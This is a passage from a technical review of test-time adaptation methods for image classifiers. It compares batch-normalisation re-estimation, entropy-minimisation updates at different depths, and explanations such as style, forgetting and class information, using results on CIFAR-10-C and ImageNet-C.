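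Schneider and colleagues suggest that corrupted images combine superficial changes, such as brightness and contrast, which early layers can correct, with higher-level changes that only late layers can correct. The shift in late layers' statistics could also be a symptom of damage that no change of statistics can repair. If a late channel responds to dog faces and heavy noise hides most of them, the channel's mean falls. Re-estimation raises the mean again but doesn't help the network detect the dogs.

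Another of their results fits this second reading. Across corruptions, the distance averaged over all layers correlated closely with the error rate, both before and after re-estimation. The corruptions that change the statistics most therefore still cause the most errors after the statistics are corrected.

The size of the shift in a layer's normalisation statistics is a poor guide to how much re-estimating them will help. When Benz and colleagues re-estimated only the last third of each network's layers on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy barely changed, even though Schneider and colleagues found some of the largest shifts in the final layers. The two studies used different images and mostly different networks, but the contrast is large enough to take seriously.

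### How far to trust new statistics in each layer

Re-estimation need not be all or nothing. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *TTN* (short for test-time normalisation), mix the source statistics with those of the current batch and learn a separate weight α, between 0 and 1, for every channel of every BN layer:

$$\tilde\mu=(1-\alpha)\,\mu_s+\alpha\,\mu_t$$

$$\tilde\sigma^2=(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_s^2+\alpha\,\sigma_t^2+\alpha(1-\alpha)\,(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2$$

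where s again stands for the source and t for the current batch. With α = 0 the layer uses only source statistics, and with α = 1 only batch statistics. The last term appears because pooling two groups with different means adds to the variance. If the source has mean 2 and variance 1, the batch has mean 3 and variance 4, and α is 0.5, the mixture has mean 2.5 and variance 2 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.75. The mixing rule of Schneider and colleagues uses one weight for the whole network and leaves this term out.

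Lim and colleagues learn α before deployment, from labelled source images, and keep all the network's other parameters fixed. They first estimate how sensitive each channel is to a shift. For 1,024 training images, they make altered copies by changing the colours, inverting them or turning them grey. They then compute how the classification loss would change with the channel's scale γ and shift β, once for the original and once for the copy. The cosine similarity s between the two gradients, averaged over images and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, gives a starting value

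$$A=\left(1-\frac{s_\gamma+s_\beta}{2}\right)^2$$

Each channel has only one γ, so the cosine similarity for one image, taken literally, shows only whether the two gradients have the same sign. The score is large for channels where the signs often differ.

In the next step, α starts at A and gradient descent adjusts it on altered training images to minimise

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\lVert\alpha-A\rVert^2$$

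where L_CE is the usual classification loss and λ is 1. The second term keeps α close to its starting value. From then on α stays fixed, so the method needs no gradients in use.

In a 40-layer Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the learned α fell from the early layers to the late ones, so normalisation used test-batch statistics more near the input and source statistics more near the output. Lim and colleagues attribute this pattern to style information in the early layers.

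Their own comparisons are a reason for caution about this explanation. The table shows the error rate on CIFAR-10-C at the worst severity, for different batch sizes and ways of setting α. The constant 0.4 is the average of all the learned weights.

| Setting of α | 200 images | 16 images | 4 images | 1 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere (source statistics) | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| 1 everywhere (batch statistics) | 14.5 | 17.1 | 26.3 | 90.0 |
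| 0.4 everywhere | 12.1 | 13.1 | 16.7 | 21.3 |
| Each layer's average | 12.8 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 18.8 |
| Learned for each channel | 11.7 | 12.1 | 13.9 | 18.0 |

With 200 images, using the same weight in every layer worked better than using each layer's average. Learning one weight per layer was no better, at 13.1%. When batches are large, the method therefore works mainly because it mixes the two kinds of statistics, not because of how the weight varies with depth. Differences between channels in the same layer add a little.

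Depth matters more with four images or fewer, where the layer averages clearly beat the constant. Sampling error is a likely reason. Feature maps shrink with depth, so a late layer has fewer positions from which to estimate a mean, and its channels may respond to objects that only a few images contain. Relying on source statistics in late layers then makes sense even if corruption shifts those layers' statistics as much as the early ones. For single images, though, a constant α of 0.1 gave an error of 15.5%, lower than any learned setting.

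The second term of the loss also pulls α towards the gradient score, so the profile partly reflects how Lim and colleagues chose to measure sensitivity. With batches of 200, starting α from random values and leaving this term out gave an almost identical error of 11.6%. The good accuracy therefore doesn't confirm that the profile is the right one.

Full re-estimation reduces accuracy on uncorrupted images. On clean CIFAR-10, it raised the error from 4.9% to 6.4% with batches of 200, while TTN left it at 4.9%. On ImageNet-C, with a ResNet-50 and batches of 64, the error was 72.2% with TTN and 74.2% with full re-estimation, a smaller gap than on CIFAR-10-C.

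Relying on a particular batch size is a practical problem, and Maharana and colleagues call it unrealistic once a network is in use. They describe MixNorm, which avoids the problem by estimating statistics for each image and refining them with a running average over earlier images. FORGE also keeps a running average, but when images arrived one at a time, Rehan and colleagues had to make each update much smaller so that the average still covered about 640 images.

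Averaging the variances of single images also misses the variance between the images' means. In the ResNet-20, this was about 8% of the total variance for Gaussian noise, 10% for fog and 16% for contrast. With batches of 64 images, it was about 0.1% for Gaussian noise.

### Late layers and the mix of classes

Suppose a late channel has the value 10 for dogs and 0 for everything else, and one training image in ten shows a dog. The stored mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3, so standardisation gives dogs a value of (10 − 1)/3 = 3 and other images about −0.3. If a batch contains only dogs, its mean is 10, and re-estimation turns every dog's value into 0. The channel then no longer indicates "dog", even though the images themselves have not changed. An early channel that responds to horizontal edges has a similar mean for dogs and other classes, so the same batch would change it much less.

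Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, tested this in a ResNet-26 trained on CIFAR-10. With batches of 500 images from a single class, full re-estimation cut accuracy from 95.0% to about 20% on clean images, and from 59.2% to about 17% on images corrupted at the highest severity. Accuracy fell most on the class that filled the batch, as in the dog example, and fell less or rose slightly on rare or absent classes.

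To find where the damage arose, they re-estimated statistics only in the layers from the first BN layer up to a chosen depth, and repeated this for every depth. On clean images with few classes per batch, accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster as they included later layers. With severe Gaussian noise and all ten classes present, stopping between the 8th and 15th of the 30 positions they tested already gave much better accuracy than the unadapted network. With fewer classes, stopping there was much better than re-estimating everything, and often better than not adapting.

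This is more direct evidence than the weights in TTN that early and late layers differ, because only depth changes between runs. However, it concerns label shift, so it shows that re-estimating late statistics can be harmful when the mix of classes changes. It doesn't show that corruption leaves late statistics unchanged.

Vianna and colleagues used this result to build Hybrid-TTN, a different method from the TTN of Lim and colleagues. It keeps the source statistics for some channels and re-estimates the rest. The share of channels that keep their source statistics grows in equal steps from none in the first BN layer to all in the last. Within each layer, the method keeps the source statistics of the channels that vary most between classes. It uses a first round of predictions to estimate which classes are present, and then chooses the channels again.

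The table gives the change in accuracy compared with the unadapted network, for batches from a single class.

| Method | Clean images | Worst severity |
|---|---|---|
| Full re-estimation | −75.1 | −42.2 |
| Depth rule with random channels | −21.9 | −5.2 |
| Hybrid-TTN | −8.0 | +3.8 |

The depth rule alone avoids most of the loss, but part of this benefit could come from re-estimating about half as many channels. Testing the same number of channels spread evenly across all layers would have separated the effect of depth from the effect of channel count.

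Lim and colleagues also sorted the corrupted CIFAR-10-C images by class, so that most batches of 200 contained a single class. Error was 77.6% with full re-estimation and 35.8% with TTN, compared with 18.3% for the unadapted network. Relying more on source statistics in late layers reduces the damage from label shift, but re-estimation can still do worse than no adaptation.

### How few layers are enough

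Rehan and colleagues re-estimated the statistics of one layer at a time in their ResNet-20, which has 21 layers where BN used to be. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 0.4 to 17 points, depending on the layer. They then ranked the layers by importance on some corruptions and tested the ranking on others. Re-estimating the top three layers gave 93% of the benefit of re-estimating all 21. Re-estimating the top eight gave 19.6 points, more than the 18.4 points from all 21, because re-estimating some of the remaining layers slightly lowered accuracy.

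The ranking seems to depend little on the corruption, since five of the six most important layers were the same for both groups of corruptions. Three layers gave 93% of the 18.4-point gain, or about 17 points, which is no more than the best single layer gave. If both figures refer to the same corruptions, the second and third layers added almost nothing, but the figures may refer to different corruptions.

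We can infer roughly where the top three layers are from their combined 112 channels. The layers in a ResNet-20's three blocks have 16, 32 and 64 channels respectively, and these widths give the correct total of 784 for all 21 layers. Three layers can total 112 channels only as 16 + 32 + 64. The selection must therefore contain one layer from block 2, one from block 3, and either one from block 1 or the opening convolution, which also has 16 channels.

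So the three most useful layers are probably spread through the whole network rather than grouped at its start. This partly agrees with Benz and colleagues, who found that re-estimating the first and the middle third of a ResNet-20 helped equally. But one layer in the last block would then be among the most useful, whereas they found that re-estimating the last third lowered accuracy by a point. Both results are possible if re-estimating one late layer helps and re-estimating several of its neighbours does harm. That would also explain why re-estimating eight layers can work better than re-estimating 21. The useful late layer could be a downsampling layer, where Schneider and colleagues found the largest shifts, but the channel count isn't enough to tell.

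The benefit also depends heavily on the type of corruption. The table compares FORGE's results for the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10-C, with statistics re-estimated in all layers, with the gains Schneider and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. The ResNet-20 results are for the highest severity, and the ResNet-50 gains are averages over all five severities, rounded to whole points.

| Corruption | ResNet-20 before | ResNet-20 after | Gain | ResNet-50 gain |
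|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 25.4 | 79.0 | +53.6 | +15 |
| Defocus blur | 45.0 | 82.0 | +37.0 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise | 25.6 | 60.3 | +34.7 | +14 |
| Zoom blur | 49.5 | 80.6 | +31.1 | +15 |
| Shot noise | 31.1 | 61.4 | +30.3 | +14 |
| Pixelation | 41.4 | 70.7 | +29.3 | +17 |
| Impulse noise | 30.8 | 54.3 | +23.5 | +17 |
| Motion blur | 56.1 | 79.4 | +23.3 | +10 |
| Frost | 52.1 | 72.4 | +20.3 | +8 |
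| Glass blur | 40.6 | 56.6 | +16.0 | +11 |
| Fog | 63.4 | 78.1 | +14.7 | +15 |
| Snow | 67.5 | 72.4 | +4.9 | +13 |
| Elastic distortion | 67.4 | 68.9 | +1.5 | +14 |
| Brightness | 86.8 | 85.7 | −1.1 | +3 |
| JPEG compression | 69.0 | 67.2 | −1.8 | +6 |

In the ResNet-20, re-estimation improves accuracy most under contrast corruption, as expected, since that corruption mainly rescales the image. Accuracy under most kinds of blur also recovers to about 80%. Blur weakens fine detail by a fixed factor, so the output of a channel that responds to detail of one size changes by a roughly constant scale, which re-estimation can cancel. Accuracy under noise also rises a lot, but it starts so low that it still ends at about 60% or below.

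Elastic distortion moves pixels around without changing their values much, and re-estimating the statistics barely improves accuracy on it. For JPEG compression and brightness, re-estimation lowers accuracy. These drops are about the same size as the one Lim and colleagues measured on clean images, so they may be the usual loss from re-estimating statistics that were already good enough.

The ResNet-50 results don't follow the same pattern. Defocus blur, which had the second-largest gain in the ResNet-20, gains nothing, and elastic distortion gains as much as Gaussian noise. ImageNet pictures are much larger than CIFAR's, so a corruption with the same name can remove different information. Results on one data set are therefore not enough to classify a corruption as "easy" or "hard" in general.

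It is also hard to tell in advance when re-estimation will help. Rehan and colleagues found that the ResNet-20 had almost the same average confidence on JPEG-compressed and snowy images (0.855 and 0.857), yet re-estimation helped only on the snowy ones. They therefore run the network with and without re-estimation for a few batches and keep re-estimating only if this raises confidence. On CIFAR-10-C, this check avoided every loss from re-estimation. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, it never switched re-estimation on and so missed a gain of 11 points.

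### Corruptions compared with other shifts

BN re-estimation works much better on artificial corruptions than on most other distribution shifts. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) tested it on both types of shift, using batches of 64. The other shifts included DomainNet126 and Office-Home, where the network is trained on one kind of picture, such as photographs, and tested on another, such as drawings.

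| Test set | Unadapted | Re-estimated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 56.5 | 79.0 | +22.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 53.6 | 63.9 | +10.3 |
| ImageNet-C | 18.2 | 31.7 | +13.5 |
| DomainNet126 | 56.7 | 59.0 | +2.3 |
| Office-Home | 59.8 | 59.3 | −0.5 |

The average for DomainNet126 covers a wide range of results, from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 8.7 across its twelve pairs of source and target. Yu and colleagues suggest that natural shifts change the means and variances less than corruptions do. That may partly explain the small average gain, but natural shifts do change these statistics, since Li and colleagues could use them to identify a photograph collection almost perfectly. Perhaps the larger problem is that a sketch of a chair lacks features the network learned from photographs, and rescaling channels can't supply them. The small gains are also some evidence against the idea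 that channel statistics carry style, since the shifts in DomainNet126 are changes of style in the ordinary sense.

Schneider and colleagues found a similar range of effects. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, re-estimation lowered a ResNet-50's error from 63.8% to 59.9%. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, it lowered the error only from 78.2% to 76.0%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies, the error stayed above 99%.

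Some natural shifts behave more like corruptions. Li and colleagues trained a network to find clouds in images from one satellite and applied it to images from two others, which differ in colour, texture and range of values. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics raised the overlap between predicted and actual clouds from 39.0% to 64.5% for one of the new satellites and from 14.5% to 29.7% for the other. A new sensor changes every image in much the same way, as the cancellation argument requires.

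Re-estimating the statistics helps little when the test data mix different corruptions. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, re-estimation lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that larger batches improve Tent on such mixtures, but that accuracy stays lower than when Tent adapts to each corruption separately. A larger batch estimates the pooled statistics more accurately, but those statistics don't fit any single corruption.

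Lim and colleagues saw much less harm from mixing on CIFAR-10-C, where it raised the error after full re-estimation only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Their network was already fairly robust to corruption, with an error of 18.3% before adaptation, so its statistics may have differed less between corruptions.

Training on far more data can make re-estimation unnecessary. Schneider and colleagues re-estimated the statistics of a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet, and its mCE fell by 9.9. For the same design trained first on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the mCE fell by only 0.1, and for a larger version it rose by 1.6.

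## Without labels, which layers can safely be updated by gradient steps?

Early layers are usually the safest to update, mainly because gradient steps on later layers can make a network give the same answer for every image. When that risk is small, early layers lose much of their advantage. With large batches, updating the middle layers works about as well. If the network returns to its original weights after each image, updating every layer works best.

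### How entropy minimisation collapses

Most label-free methods that use gradients lower the entropy H of the network's own predictions, as Tent does. Let z_k be the score that the last layer gives class k, and p_k the probability that the network computes from the scores. The slope of the entropy with respect to one score is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k}=-p_k\,(\log p_k+H)$$

If a gradient step acted on the scores directly, it would raise the score of every class with a probability above e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the prediction, and lower the others. Suppose a network gives a blurred photograph a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". The entropy is 0.67 and e^(−0.67) is 0.51, so the step would raise the score for "cat" and lower the score for "dog". This helps if the animal is a cat, but if it is a dog, the network becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

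Each gradient step changes weights that the network also uses for later images. If noise makes many images look slightly like cats, each step makes "cat" a more likely answer for the next image too. Eventually the network may give "cat" a probability of 1 for every image. The entropy is then zero, its lowest possible value, even though, with ten equally common classes, the network is wrong 90% of the time. Further steps can't correct this, because the entropy's slope approaches zero for every class as one probability approaches 1.

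Gradient updates without labels can make a network predict one class for nearly every image, which researchers call collapse. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, observed it in a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which computes means and variances within each image, so an unusual batch can't distort them. The network collapsed on images with Gaussian noise at the highest severity but stayed stable at the middle severity. The gradients grew suddenly as the collapse began, then shrank almost to zero.

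When images arrived one at a time, Tent lowered this network's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 30.6% to 21.5%. In a ResNet-50 with ordinary batch normalisation, accuracy fell from 18.0% to 0.1%. Much of that larger loss probably comes from computing the normalisation statistics on a single image rather than from the gradient steps.

Collapse has remedies other than the choice of layers. Niu and colleagues designed a method called SAR that skips images whose entropy exceeds 40% of the maximum, since many of them produce large, unreliable gradients. It also looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the entropy much, and restores the original weights if the average entropy falls too low. In their test on images sorted by class, the group-normalised ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 30.6% without adaptation. Plain entropy minimisation reduced this to 24.6%. Skipping the high-entropy images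 raised it to 31.7%, and adding the search for stable weights raised it to 37.0%.

Depth probably matters because updating a late layer can directly push every image towards one class, for example by strengthening a feature that the classifier uses to predict "cat". Updating an early layer can change only simple patterns such as edges and colours, which the frozen later layers still have to process. That makes it harder, though not impossible, for early updates to produce the same prediction for every image.

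### Resetting the network or letting changes build up

Lee and colleagues compared layers with and without resets in 2022, using a method called MEMO. For each test image x, they made 32 altered copies a_i(x) and averaged the network's predictions for them:

$$\bar p(y)=\frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}p(y\mid a_i(x))$$

MEMO takes one or two gradient steps to lower the entropy of this average. The entropy is low only when the predictions are confident and agree with one another. The network then classifies the original image. The version with resets restores the source weights before the next image, while the continuous version lets the changes accumulate.

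The table gives accuracy at the worst severity. The CIFAR-10-C results are for a ResNet-26 on ten corruptions, and in those results the "first block" includes the opening convolution.

| Part updated | CIFAR-10-C, resets | CIFAR-10-C, continuous | ImageNet-C, resets | ImageNet-C, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| All layers | 71.7 | 69.7 | 47.8 | 1.8 |
| First layer | 69.0 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 46.4 |
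| First block | 69.0 | 75.3 | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| Last layer | 67.9 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |

With resets, updating all layers works best on both benchmarks. On CIFAR-10-C it gains 3.9 points, while updating only the first layer gains 1.2. That smaller gain may count against the idea that the first layer is simply the right place to correct a corruption, though one or two steps on a single layer may be too few to make the correction.

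With continuous updating, the order reverses. Accuracy rises to 75.4% when only the first layer is updated, as its small corrections add up, and falls to 69.7% when all layers are updated. Lee and colleagues followed the runs on Gaussian noise over time and found that, as more images arrived, updating all layers worked less well and updating the first layer worked better. Much of the early-layer advantage in these experiments therefore comes from stability under repeated updates.

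The results for individual corruptions support this. Under continuous updating, adapting only the first layer beats adapting all layers by an average of 13.9 points on the three kinds of noise, but by only 2.2 on the other seven corruptions. With labels, retraining only block 1 did worst on noise, relative to retraining the whole network. This reversal is hard to explain by where in the network noise does its damage. Stability explains it more easily, because the unadapted network gets only about half of the noisy images right and entropy minimisation often reinforces its mistakes.

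The collapse to 1.8% on ImageNet-C is less direct evidence about convolutional networks, because the network was RVT*-small, a vision transformer. Lee and colleagues tested it on 2,000 images per corruption, using the settings recommended for MEMO with resets. A lower learning rate might have prevented the collapse. With the same settings, updating only the first layer also reduced accuracy on some corruptions, for example from 55.2% to 46.5% on fog.

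For CIFAR-10-C, the learning rate and other settings were chosen on 1,000 corrupted images, presumably using labels. Someone without labels couldn't repeat this step, and a badly chosen learning rate matters more when changes build up.

Lee and colleagues also tried freezing layers with Tent, but dropped the experiment because it "did not produce expected results". They point out that Tent changes only the BN layers, whereas MEMO can change every weight. The first layer's advantage under MEMO may not hold for methods that update so few parameters.

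### Adding small trainable layers at different depths

Kim, Han and Hwang (2025) give the clearest comparison of depths in *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation*. They leave all the original weights unchanged and add small convolutional modules beside the network. Each module computes a correction from the features at that point, scales it by a learned factor and adds it to those features. The modules start with random weights, and they train them at test time with Tent's entropy loss. The BN layers take their means and variances from the current batch but keep their learned scales and shifts.

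Kim and colleagues placed these modules early, in the middle or late in the network, and in every combination of these positions. The table gives error rates at the worst severity for batches of 4 and 128 images. The networks seem to have been a 28-layer Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10-C and a ResNeXt for CIFAR-100-C, judging by matching figures elsewhere in the paper.

| Position of the added layers | CIFAR-10-C, 4 images | CIFAR-10-C, 128 images | CIFAR-100-C, 4 images | CIFAR-100-C, 128 images |
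|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 29.4 | 19.0 | 48.0 | 32.3 |
| Middle | 33.9 | 19.0 | 80.2 | 32.4 |
| Late | 64.6 | 21.0 | 98.4 | 75.2 |
| Early and middle | 33.4 | 18.3 | 80.8 | 31.7 |
| Early and late | 63.4 | 20.0 | 98.5 | 71.2 |
| Middle and late | 67.5 | 20.3 | 98.5 | 69.8 |
| All three | 66.9 | 19.6 | 98.4 | 67.8 |

With four images per batch, the early position is clearly the best. With 128 images, early and middle are equally good, and using both is 0.6 or 0.7 points better. Adding late layers to the early, middle or early-and-middle arrangement raises the error on both test sets and at both batch sizes.

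This is good evidence that updating late layers is risky, but early layers do better than middle ones only with small batches. Kim and colleagues conclude that most shifts mainly change low-level features. However, early and middle layers do equally well with large batches, which fits an explanation based on stability better. A batch of four images gives a noisy gradient, and the later a module sits, the more directly it can turn that noise into a wrong answer.

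Late modules are probably also much larger, because later blocks have more channels, so the comparison doesn't fully separate depth from size.

On CIFAR-10-C with large batches, updating late modules does little harm. The resulting error is 21.0%, the same as Yu and colleagues measured after re-estimation alone for a network with the same unadapted accuracy. On CIFAR-100-C, updating late modules gives an error of 75.2%, far above the unadapted ResNeXt's 46.4%.

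Updating early modules isn't always safe either. With four images per batch, it gives 48.0% error on CIFAR-100-C, slightly worse than no adaptation. Kim and colleagues also ran the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C one after another, in batches of 16 and without resetting the network. Tent's error was 98.4% when it updated the BN layers and 97.7% when it updated early modules instead, so the network collapsed either way.

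The benefit of early modules also depends on how stable the method already is. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C with batches of four, replacing BN updates with early modules lowered Tent's error from 51.4% to 29.1%. The same change lowered SAR's error only from 31.4% to 31.3%, and SAR has its own protection against collapse. If early layers mainly helped by correcting the corruption in the right place, SAR should have gained more.

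### Updating a few selected convolutions

In *FoCTTA*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) update a few of the network's own convolutional layers. Before deployment, they train the network briefly on labelled source images with changed colours and other alterations, and record the average size of each layer's gradient. They select the layers with the largest gradients, which are mostly early ones. During use, they update these layers to lower the entropy of the more confident predictions, with a penalty that keeps the layers' outputs close to their original values.

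They tested a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C at the worst severity, with batches of 32 and no resets between corruptions:

| Part updated | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 43.5 |
| All convolutional layers | 89.7 |
| Last layer | 21.6 |
| BN layers | 21.2 |
| Selected layers (FoCTTA) | 18.9 |

Updating all the convolutions leaves accuracy near chance. Updating the last layer or the BN layers gives almost the same error as re-estimation alone, which Yu and colleagues measured at 21.0%, so the gradient steps seem to add nothing there. Updating the selected layers gives an error about two points lower than re-estimation alone.

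Choosing which layers to update matters even more on CIFAR-100-C, where Hu and colleagues used a 40-layer Wide ResNet. The error was 35.8% when they updated only the selected layers and 98.7% when they updated all the convolutions. Keeping the selection but removing the penalty gave 36.1%, so nearly all the reduction in error came from updating fewer layers.

They tested whether the choice of layers matters, using three rules to pick five layers to update. Picking by gradient size, which favours early layers, gave the highest accuracy on all three benchmarks. A rule that favours deeper layers and another that picks layers throughout the network both gave lower accuracy than no adaptation. This is some evidence that early layers are better to update, and that the harm doesn't come only from updating many layers. But five late layers contain far more weights than five early ones, so the number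 of weights updated may again explain part of the difference.

Updating every layer doesn't have to cause collapse. Hu and colleagues also tested LAW, a method from 2024 that can update all layers but estimates how far to adapt each one. The table compares error rates on CIFAR-10-C for different batch sizes.

| Method | 128 images | 32 images | 4 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
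| Tent (all BN layers) | 25.6 | 46.5 | 86.4 |
| LAW (all layers, adjusted separately) | 16.3 | 18.6 | 78.2 |
| FoCTTA (selected layers) | 16.7 | 18.9 | 35.7 |

With 32 to 128 images per batch, LAW and FoCTTA are within half a point of each other. With four images, only FoCTTA still improves on the unadapted network, though not on every dataset. On CIFAR-100-C at this batch size, its error was 73.6%, compared with 46.8% without adaptation.

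Tent's error with 32 images is 46.5%, more than twice the 21.2% for updating BN layers in the previous table, although the network and batch size are the same. So details other than the choice of layers make a large difference.

### Freezing the last normalisation layers

When a method updates only the scales and shifts of normalisation layers, depth matters much less. In *POEM*, Yi, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran Tent on four ImageNet-C corruptions at the worst severity, with batches of 64. A ResNet-50 reached 31.4% accuracy when they updated only the shallow normalisation layers and 31.0% when they updated all of them. "Shallow" probably means everything before the last block, since their method works best when they split the network there.

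These figures show that updating the last normalisation layers doesn't improve Tent in this setting. They don't show that early layers are better than late ones, because Yi and colleagues report no run that updates only the late layers. A difference of 0.4 points is weak evidence that late updates do harm.

Freezing the late layers didn't prevent failure in a vision transformer. Its accuracy on images with snow was 24.4% without adaptation, but fell to 10.7% when all normalisation layers were updated and to 10.8% when only the shallow ones were.

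SAR also leaves the normalisation parameters of the top layers unchanged. Yi and colleagues note that this saves little computing time, because gradients still have to pass back through the frozen layers to reach the earlier ones. Niu and colleagues' ablation tests SAR's filter, its search for stable weights and its resets, but not its choice of layers. SAR's good results therefore can't establish that updating late layers is risky, let alone that early layers are the right place to adapt.

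Yi and colleagues found a way to adapt late layers that does help. They copy the last block of the network, freeze the original block, and update the normalisation layers in the copy and those before it. They then average the predictions from the copy and the original. Adding such a copy to Tent raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy on the four corruptions from 32.4% to 36.2%. Copying the last two blocks gave 35.4%, and the last three gave 35.2%.

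About two-thirds of the gain from copying the last block came from one corruption, contrast, where accuracy rose from 25.3% to 35.6%. Averaging two sets of predictions can also raise accuracy by itself. Still, the result suggests that late layers can learn something useful from corrupted images, as long as the network also keeps its original late layers.

### Adapting only the first layer

Shin and Kim (2024), in *L-TTA*, restrict adaptation to the stem, the opening part of the network. They rebuild it so that it separates coarse structure from fine detail before the first convolution, and add a module that multiplies each channel by a factor m between 0 and 1. The module also outputs a variance v that expresses its uncertainty about m. Adaptation lowers the average over channels of

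$$\frac{(1-m)^2}{2v}+\frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi v)$$

This loss is small when m is close to 1 and the variance is low. It depends only on the stem, so gradients don't have to pass through the rest of the network. With an entropy loss, even an update to the first layer requires a backward pass from the final prediction. On ImageNet-C, Shin and Kim's method needed 1.7% of the memory that entropy-based methods used.

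The rebuilt stem first needs ten passes of training on source images, and this alone makes the network more robust. The table gives error rates at the highest severity, with batches of 128.

| Network and test set | Original network | Rebuilt stem, no adaptation | Rebuilt stem, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26, CIFAR-10-C | 36.6 | 30.8 | 17.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 82.0 | 72.6 | 64.9 |

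Adapting the stem recovers a good deal of accuracy, but the final error on CIFAR-10-C is about the same as the 17.3% that Wang and colleagues got with a 26-layer ResNet by re-estimating only the batch-norm statistics.

On ImageNet-C, Shin and Kim list an error of 78.5% for Tent, which makes their method look much better. But their Tent figures for all 15 corruptions are identical to the ones Niu and colleagues measured on a group-normalised ResNet-50 with one image at a time. With batch normalisation and batches of 64, Yi and colleagues measured an accuracy of 41.0% for Tent. That is an error of 59.0%, about six points lower than the error from adapting only the stem.

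L-TTA shows that adapting the first layer can help, but not that it is the best layer to adapt, because Shin and Kim did not apply the same loss to later layers. They suggest trying this on data sets with many classes, where the first layer seems to have less effect.

Even the first layer can drift too far. On ImageNet-C, continued updates to it eventually made the network diverge, so Shin and Kim restored its original weights every ten batches. On CIFAR-100-C, the network stayed stable without resets.

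## Is style the reason, or do other explanations fit as well?

Other explanations fit at least as well. Training on images in varied styles makes networks more robust to corruption, but simpler random changes to the training images work as well or better. None of these experiments shows that the benefit comes from the early layers.

### Four explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | Prediction | Observation that would set it apart |
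|---|---|---|
| Style: early layers hold an image's style, and corruption changes it | Early layers matter most when a corruption changes colour and texture | The early-layer lead disappears for distortions that leave style alone |
| Entry point: a fault is easiest to undo where it enters the network | The best part to retrain depends on where the fault is, not on what kind it is | Retraining a later block works best when the damage is in that block |
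| Forgetting: training fewer weights preserves more of what the network learned | The lead shrinks with more labels, or with a reset after each image | Other ways of limiting change work as well as freezing layers |
| Class information: late channel statistics differ between classes | Changing late layers does more harm when the mix of classes is unusual | Changing late statistics does little harm when the mix is normal |

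More than one of these explanations can be true. Lee and colleagues combine the entry-point and forgetting explanations, Eastwood and colleagues reason similarly, and neither argument depends on style. If the early layers can learn to extract the same edges from blurred digits as from sharp ones, the later layers don't need to relearn anything.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues clearly supports the entry-point explanation. When they deliberately damaged one part of a network, retraining that part repaired the network, whichever part it was. The test images were clean, so style can't have been the reason. With real corruptions the effect is weaker, since retraining block 2 works nearly as well as retraining block 1.

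Several results support forgetting as an explanation. On CIFAR-10-C, the advantage of retraining only block 1 over retraining the whole network shrank as labels increased, and penalising weight changes while retraining every layer recovered much of that advantage. With MEMO, updating all layers was even the best option when the network returned to its original weights after each image. But forgetting explains only why it helps to change the weights less, not why the last layer, despite being small, is the worst part to retrain.

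Class information matters most when re-estimating statistics without labels on batches with few classes. In the networks that Benz and colleagues tested with ordinary batches, re-estimating the statistics of late layers mostly didn't help, but it did little harm. Class information also can't explain much of the result with labels, because training on labels pushes the network to keep the classes apart.

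The style explanation fits the differences between corruptions poorly. In the experiment by Kaplun and colleagues, block 1 had its largest leads over full retraining on JPEG compression (3.6 points) and pixelation (3.0), which remove detail. Saturation, which changes only colour and is the clearest change of style in the set, gave a smaller lead (2.2). The set doesn't include elastic distortion, which would have been the most informative test because it bends shapes but largely preserves colour and texture.

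### Training on stylised images

Separate evidence on style comes from experiments that change the training images instead of adapting the network afterwards. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on photographs repainted in the styles of paintings and found that this made the networks more robust to corruption. They attributed the improvement to shape bias, the tendency to recognise an object by its outline rather than its surface texture.

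Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, separated shape from style. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes, using ordinary photographs together with different altered images, including edge maps, which are black-and-white outlines without texture. To measure shape bias, they used 100 images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin, and counted how often a network chose the shape's class and how often the texture's. The last column gives average accuracy over the 15 standard corruptions at all severities.

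| Images added to the photographs | Chose shape | Chose texture | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

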